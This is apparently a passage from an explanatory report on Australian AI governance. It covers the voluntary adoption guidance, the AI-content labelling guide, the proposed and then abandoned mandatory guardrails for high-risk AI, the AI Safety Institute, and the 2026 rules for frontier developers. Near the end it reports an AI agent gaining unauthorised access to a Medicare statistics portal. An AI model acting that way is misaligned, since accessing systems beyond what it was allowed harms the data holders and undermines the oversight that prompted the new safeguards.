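It published them in two versions. The simpler one, *Foundations*, is for organisations that are starting to use AI. In it, the National AI Centre lists 30 actions, 13 of them for getting started, and links to templates such as an AI policy and a register of AI systems. The longer version, *Implementation practices*, is for governance professionals and technical experts. It has 74 numbered items, compared with the standard's 116, though many of the 74 have several parts.

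The National AI Centre says it carried over every practice in the standard, and it provides a table matching old clauses to new ones. Several of the table's references are to items that do not exist. For example, it matches the old clause on reviewing complaints to item 2.4.2, but the corresponding text is in 2.3.2. The Centre repeated this mistake when it reissued the document in July 2026.

The Centre removed the worked examples, including the warehouse one. Stakeholder engagement lost its separate guardrail and became part of the second practice. Industry had asked for more help with procurement, but the Centre removed the separate procurement notes and left shorter instructions, such as asking suppliers for proof of testing.

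The guidance for developers came out 13 months after the Department promised it. It separates model developers, who train models, from system developers, who combine a model with databases, filters and user interfaces. More than a dozen items are specifically for developers. Developers should tell deployers about test results and known risks, and build in ways for people to intervene. Developers of general-purpose AI should also test for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The title no longer includes the word "safety", but the guidance, which is still voluntary, goes further than the old document on the most capable models.

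Data61's part in this version is better documented. In CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, Data61's Privacy Technology Group says it led the work on sections 4.2 and 4.4. Section 4.2 covers transparency and explainability. Section 4.4 is a single instruction to follow a forthcoming guide on AI-generated content. The glossary also cites the 2024 evaluation framework by Xia, Zhu and colleagues for its definition of "evaluation".

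In December, CSIRO (2025) claimed more broadly that it had developed the guidance in partnership with the National AI Centre, and described it as a guide for newcomers to AI. The version for newcomers is *Foundations*, which the Centre credits in its *Acknowledgements* to the Gradient Institute and itself. The Centre thanks Data61 there for its expertise on the guidance as a whole. CSIRO was clearly a partner, but its summary gives it too much credit for the introductory version.

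### Labelling AI-generated content

The guide was published on 28 November 2025, according to MLex's *Label, watermark AI-generated content, Australian government tells businesses* (2025). It completed the work on labels and watermarks that the government had announced in January 2024. The National AI Centre developed the guide "working with Data 61" and used AI to help produce it, according to the Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025).

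The guide describes three methods. A label is visible text, such as "generated by AI", and is the easiest method to use but also easy to remove. A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, which may be invisible to people and readable only with a detection tool. Metadata is a record in the file of who made the content and how they edited it. Model developers usually build the watermark, system developers check that it persists, and deployers apply labels and explain them to their audience. The Centre warns that people can tamper with all three methods and recommends combining them for greater transparency.

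How much a business should disclose depends on the harm the content could do and how much of the work AI did. Fox Rothschild's *Australian Government AI Transparency Guide Helpful for US Companies Too* (2025) gives the example of a journalist who writes with an AI-enabled word processor and personally reviews and edits the article. The guide rates this a moderate risk and suggests considering a label.

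The guide is not legislation, as the law firm Cowell Clarke notes in *Claude is watermarking AI-generated content*. European rules may do more than the guide to bring watermarks to Australian offices. By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed at least part of an EU code on the subject.

By November 2026 the National AI Centre had grouped the labelling guide with the two versions of the adoption guidance under the heading *Essential AI practices* on a new government site, ai.gov.au. In *A new front door for AI in Australia*, which introduced the site in May, the Centre's executive director, Lee Hickin (2026), said that uncertainty about the right level of governance was one of the biggest obstacles to using AI.

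The site's shorter labelling advice, the National AI Centre's *Be clear about AI-generated content*, warns that even a small edit can change the meaning of a text, such as changing "did" to "did not". The original guide treats spelling and grammar checks as minor assistance. A business that looks only at how much of a document AI wrote could therefore overlook a small edit that changes its meaning.

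## What mandatory guardrails were proposed for high-risk AI, and why were they dropped?

While the National AI Centre was preparing its voluntary standard, the Department was working on rules that companies would have to follow. It sought advice from the temporary AI Expert Group that the government had promised in January 2024. The group's role, according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), was to advise on work to "develop options for mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The government would decide whether to adopt the guardrails.

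### The AI Expert Group

The group first met on 2 February 2024 and its term ended on 30 June. Husic named twelve members in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024):

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Bronwyn Fox | CSIRO's chief scientist |
| Aurélie Jacquet | Chair of Australia's national AI standards committee |
| Terri Janke | Indigenous cultural and intellectual property |
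| Angus Lang | Barrister in intellectual property and AI |
| Simon Lucey | Director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning |
| Jeannie Paterson | Co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics |
| Ed Santow | Co-founder of the Human Technology Institute |
| Nicolas Suzor | Governance of digital technologies |
| Toby Walsh | AI researcher with "leading roles at Data 61 and UNSW" |
| Kimberlee Weatherall | Chief investigator at a research centre on automated decisions |
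| Peta Wyeth | Human-computer interaction |
| Bill Simpson-Young | Chief executive of the Gradient Institute |

Two of the group's members, Fox and Walsh, had ties to CSIRO, although Husic did not say what Walsh's role at Data61 was. The list does not include Zhu or anyone whom Husic presented as speaking for an AI company or a business association. The opposition called the group a "missed opportunity", according to Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024).

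Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute all helped develop the voluntary standard, and each had a connection to the group. This overlap may be one reason nine of the ten mandatory guardrails are so similar to the voluntary ones. But the members did not necessarily agree about legislation. In 2023 the Gradient Institute argued for using existing law in most applications, and a year later its chief executive was advising on mandatory guardrails.

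The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), with advice from the group, and published it in September, two months after the group's term ended. Officials say in the paper that they also drew on earlier consultations and on discussions with industry, researchers, community groups and other agencies. A proposal in the paper is therefore evidence that the Department was considering it, but not that Fox, Walsh or anyone else in the group recommended it.

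### Which uses were high-risk?

The Department did not offer a fixed list of high-risk uses. It proposed that organisations assess their own systems against six principles:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law
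- how severe and extensive any of these harms would be

The Department said that software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk. It can shut a person out of work, which is a significant effect on an individual, and it can do the same to a whole group. The Department cited a real system that discriminated against women applying for software engineering jobs. The harm is also extensive, because an employer can run the software on every application it receives, while a biased human recruiter might read a few hundred.

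Automated rostering is harder to classify, and the Department wrote only that it "could be" high-risk. Suppose a supermarket's software keeps giving 6 am shifts to parents who have nobody to mind their children at that hour. They turn the shifts down and lose pay. The same software may do little harm if it prompts staff to enter their caring duties before it assigns shifts. By contrast, the Department thought software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records was unlikely to be high-risk.

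The rostering case shows that the definition is circular, because an organisation could consider how well its own safeguards worked when judging severity. The supermarket could say that its software already allows for caring duties, conclude that the system is not high-risk, and so avoid the guardrail that would have made it test that claim. Submitters had warned in 2023 that companies have an incentive to understate their systems' risk, and the definition gave them an apparently legitimate way to do so.

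A list like the one in the European Union's AI Act would leave less to companies' judgement. But a list that simply named "employment" could also cover payroll software, and it would need updating as new uses appeared. The Department asked the public which approach it preferred, and whether Australia should ban some uses.

### General-purpose models

The six principles work only when somebody can foresee how people will use a system. The Department proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. It reasoned that by the time anyone foresees a particular harm from such a model, it may be too late to prevent it.

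The proposal was very broad because the Department's definition covered any model that could serve a variety of purposes, either as it stood or after being adapted. This would include both the largest commercial model and a small language model that a student downloads and adapts. The EU puts some duties on all general-purpose models and reserves heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk". The Department did ask about narrower tests, such as advice from a scientific panel or a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 calculations used in training.

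It also proposed to divide the work along the supply chain, as CSIRO had urged in 2023. The developer of a general-purpose model would test it for dangerous capabilities and address the risks of every foreseeable use by its customers. A hospital that bought access to the model would assess only its own use. The hospital couldn't change a model that the developer ran remotely, but it could adapt one that the developer had released publicly. The Department had not decided how much a deployer, such as the hospital, could change a model before taking on a developer's duties.

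### Certification

The proposed mandatory guardrails differed from the voluntary standard mainly in the tenth. In the voluntary standard, the tenth guardrail is about engaging with the people a system affects. The mandatory version would instead have required conformity assessments to "demonstrate and certify compliance" with the other nine. The Department still called engagement critical, but treated it as part of implementing the other guardrails properly.

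Certification would have added the outside check that the voluntary standard lacked, but a certificate's value depends on who issues it. The CV-scanning company could certify itself at little cost, but a job applicant would learn little from the certificate. An independent assessor would be more convincing, but Australia would need enough assessors who understood both recruitment and machine learning.

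### Three legal routes

The Department put forward three ways to make the guardrails binding: adding them to existing laws one sector at a time, passing a framework law with amendments to connect it to existing laws, or creating a new AI Act covering the whole economy.

Under the sector-by-sector approach, Parliament would write testing duties for the CV scanner into employment or discrimination law. Regulators would work with laws they already knew, but a bank's credit-scoring software might have different duties, or none until Parliament changed banking law. A framework law could define "high-risk" and the guardrails once and leave enforcement to the existing regulators. An AI Act would put the duties in one place and could cover systems that fall outside existing regulators' responsibilities, but a company might have to answer under two laws for the same conduct.

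The Australian Academy of Science favoured an AI Act. Industry bodies were warier, as they had been in 2023, and so was the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Much of the disagreement was about what existing law can do. If discrimination law already prohibits the use of a CV scanner that unfairly rejects women, a second set of rules adds paperwork and may deter companies from offering useful products. The counterargument is that rejected applicants usually don't know that software made the decision, let alone have evidence of how it works.

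The Department had taken the second view. It wrote that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Its reasons were that many laws assume a human makes the decision, that people who suffer harm struggle to prove it without access to the system, and that few rules apply while a developer is training a model. It pointed out that Australia already regulates medicines before they reach the market, rather than relying only on lawsuits after patients are harmed.

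### The Senate inquiry

A Senate committee was examining AI at the same time. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* for the inquiry included bias, discrimination and error, the approaches other countries were taking, and the benefits of adopting AI. CSIRO gave evidence in May 2024, about four months before the Department released the proposals paper, so it can't count as support for the ten guardrails or any of the three legal routes.

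In November 2024 the committee supported dedicated legislation for the whole economy. It wanted principles for identifying high-risk uses and a list of examples that included general-purpose models. The list would have left less room for self-assessment than the Department's principles alone.

Coalition senators dissented. They accepted that AI posed risks to security, intellectual property and democratic institutions, but did not want regulation to get in the way of jobs and productivity. According to the Australian Government's reply (2026), they commented on all 13 of the committee's recommendations but offered no alternatives.

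### The reversal

Ayres replaced Husic as minister in May 2025, after the federal election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The commission regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed rules would reduce that gain.

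The commission advised the government to pause, but the government went further and gave up the mandatory guardrails under all three options. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to help find their weaknesses. Journalists have since written that the government dropped its plans for an AI Act, but an act was only one of the three options.

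Andrew Charlton made the government's case in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as assistant technology minister in mid-2026. He argued that because AI will affect every part of society, every relevant regulator should deal with it, using existing laws and new powers where necessary. He called this "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". The argument has some merit, because the medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI regulator would in its first few years, and it can use its existing powers without waiting for an act of Parliament.

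Former members of the expert group, including Weatherall, objected to the reversal. Most of the gaps the Department itself had described in 2024 remained, which supported their objection. As a partial fix, from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. A rejected job applicant may be able to learn from such a policy that software was involved, but the employer still has no general duty to test the software for bias before using it.

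It is hard to say which cause mattered most. The change of minister and the commission's advice both came before the decision, but the timing does not prove that either caused it. The plan's first goal was to capture the economic opportunity of AI, partly by attracting global investment, which gave the government a reason to welcome advice to wait. The Department had argued in 2024 that guardrails would increase adoption by building trust. The government still made this argument after dropping the guardrails, with Charlton saying in 2026 that safety and innovation were partners.

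The Australian Government formally replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. It said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It also listed work in progress, including a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, which would cover a benefits agency but not a private recruiter. The framework followed the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

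### The AI Safety Institute and CSIRO's part in it

The government set aside A$29.8 million for the institute over four years, and A$7.9 million a year after that. When ministers announced it in November 2025, Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that it would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. But according to the March response, the institute "will not be a regulator". It tests advanced models and advises ministers, agencies and regulators, who must do any enforcing themselves.

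The newsletter webcam complained in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that the institute "has no real powers" and only a modest budget for an enormous job. The philosopher is Kate Conroy, the institute's first head. The lack of powers matters more for access than for research, because a body that can't compel companies to hand over models has to rely on their goodwill. The institute does have agreements with some leading AI companies, and in May 2026 it gained access to the testing methods of its British and Canadian counterparts.

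Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department, names CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, among its technical partners. Charlton said that CSIRO leads a project on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and that the institute and British partners support it. The project looks at how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale, and Charlton expected results later in 2026. He greeted Zhu by name at the start of the speech, as a research director at CSIRO, but did not say who was running the project.

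In the same speech, Charlton argued that unaligned systems should not get into critical infrastructure, and compared AI with aviation: "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification." But the tenth guardrail would have introduced compulsory certification for high-risk AI, and his government had abandoned it the previous December.

### Mandatory rules return for frontier developers

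The policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. An Office of AI in his department began coordinating their design the same day, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The government aimed to make the standards law by early 2027, as CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported. The announcement dealt largely with economic terms, such as making AI data centres pay for new power supply and protecting artists' copyright.

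In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and in September, after the breach, the government commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies, with a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks as requirements. The measures are to form part of the Australian AI Standards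 legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*.

This brings back part of the 2024 proposal. Independent evaluation resembles the conformity assessment that the government had dropped, and the developers of the most advanced models would again face binding duties. But the announced duties cover only frontier models, rather than all general-purpose models, and they fall on the companies behind those models, not on everyone who uses AI in a high-risk setting. OpenAI would have to report an incident like the Medicare breach. A small company selling a CV scanner built on a simpler model would have no new duties under these measures, although the scanner was the Department's example of high-risk AI.

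The government may still revisit such uses. A separate committee inquiry is examining whether existing laws, including consumer protection law, are adequate, with its report due on 30 November 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).
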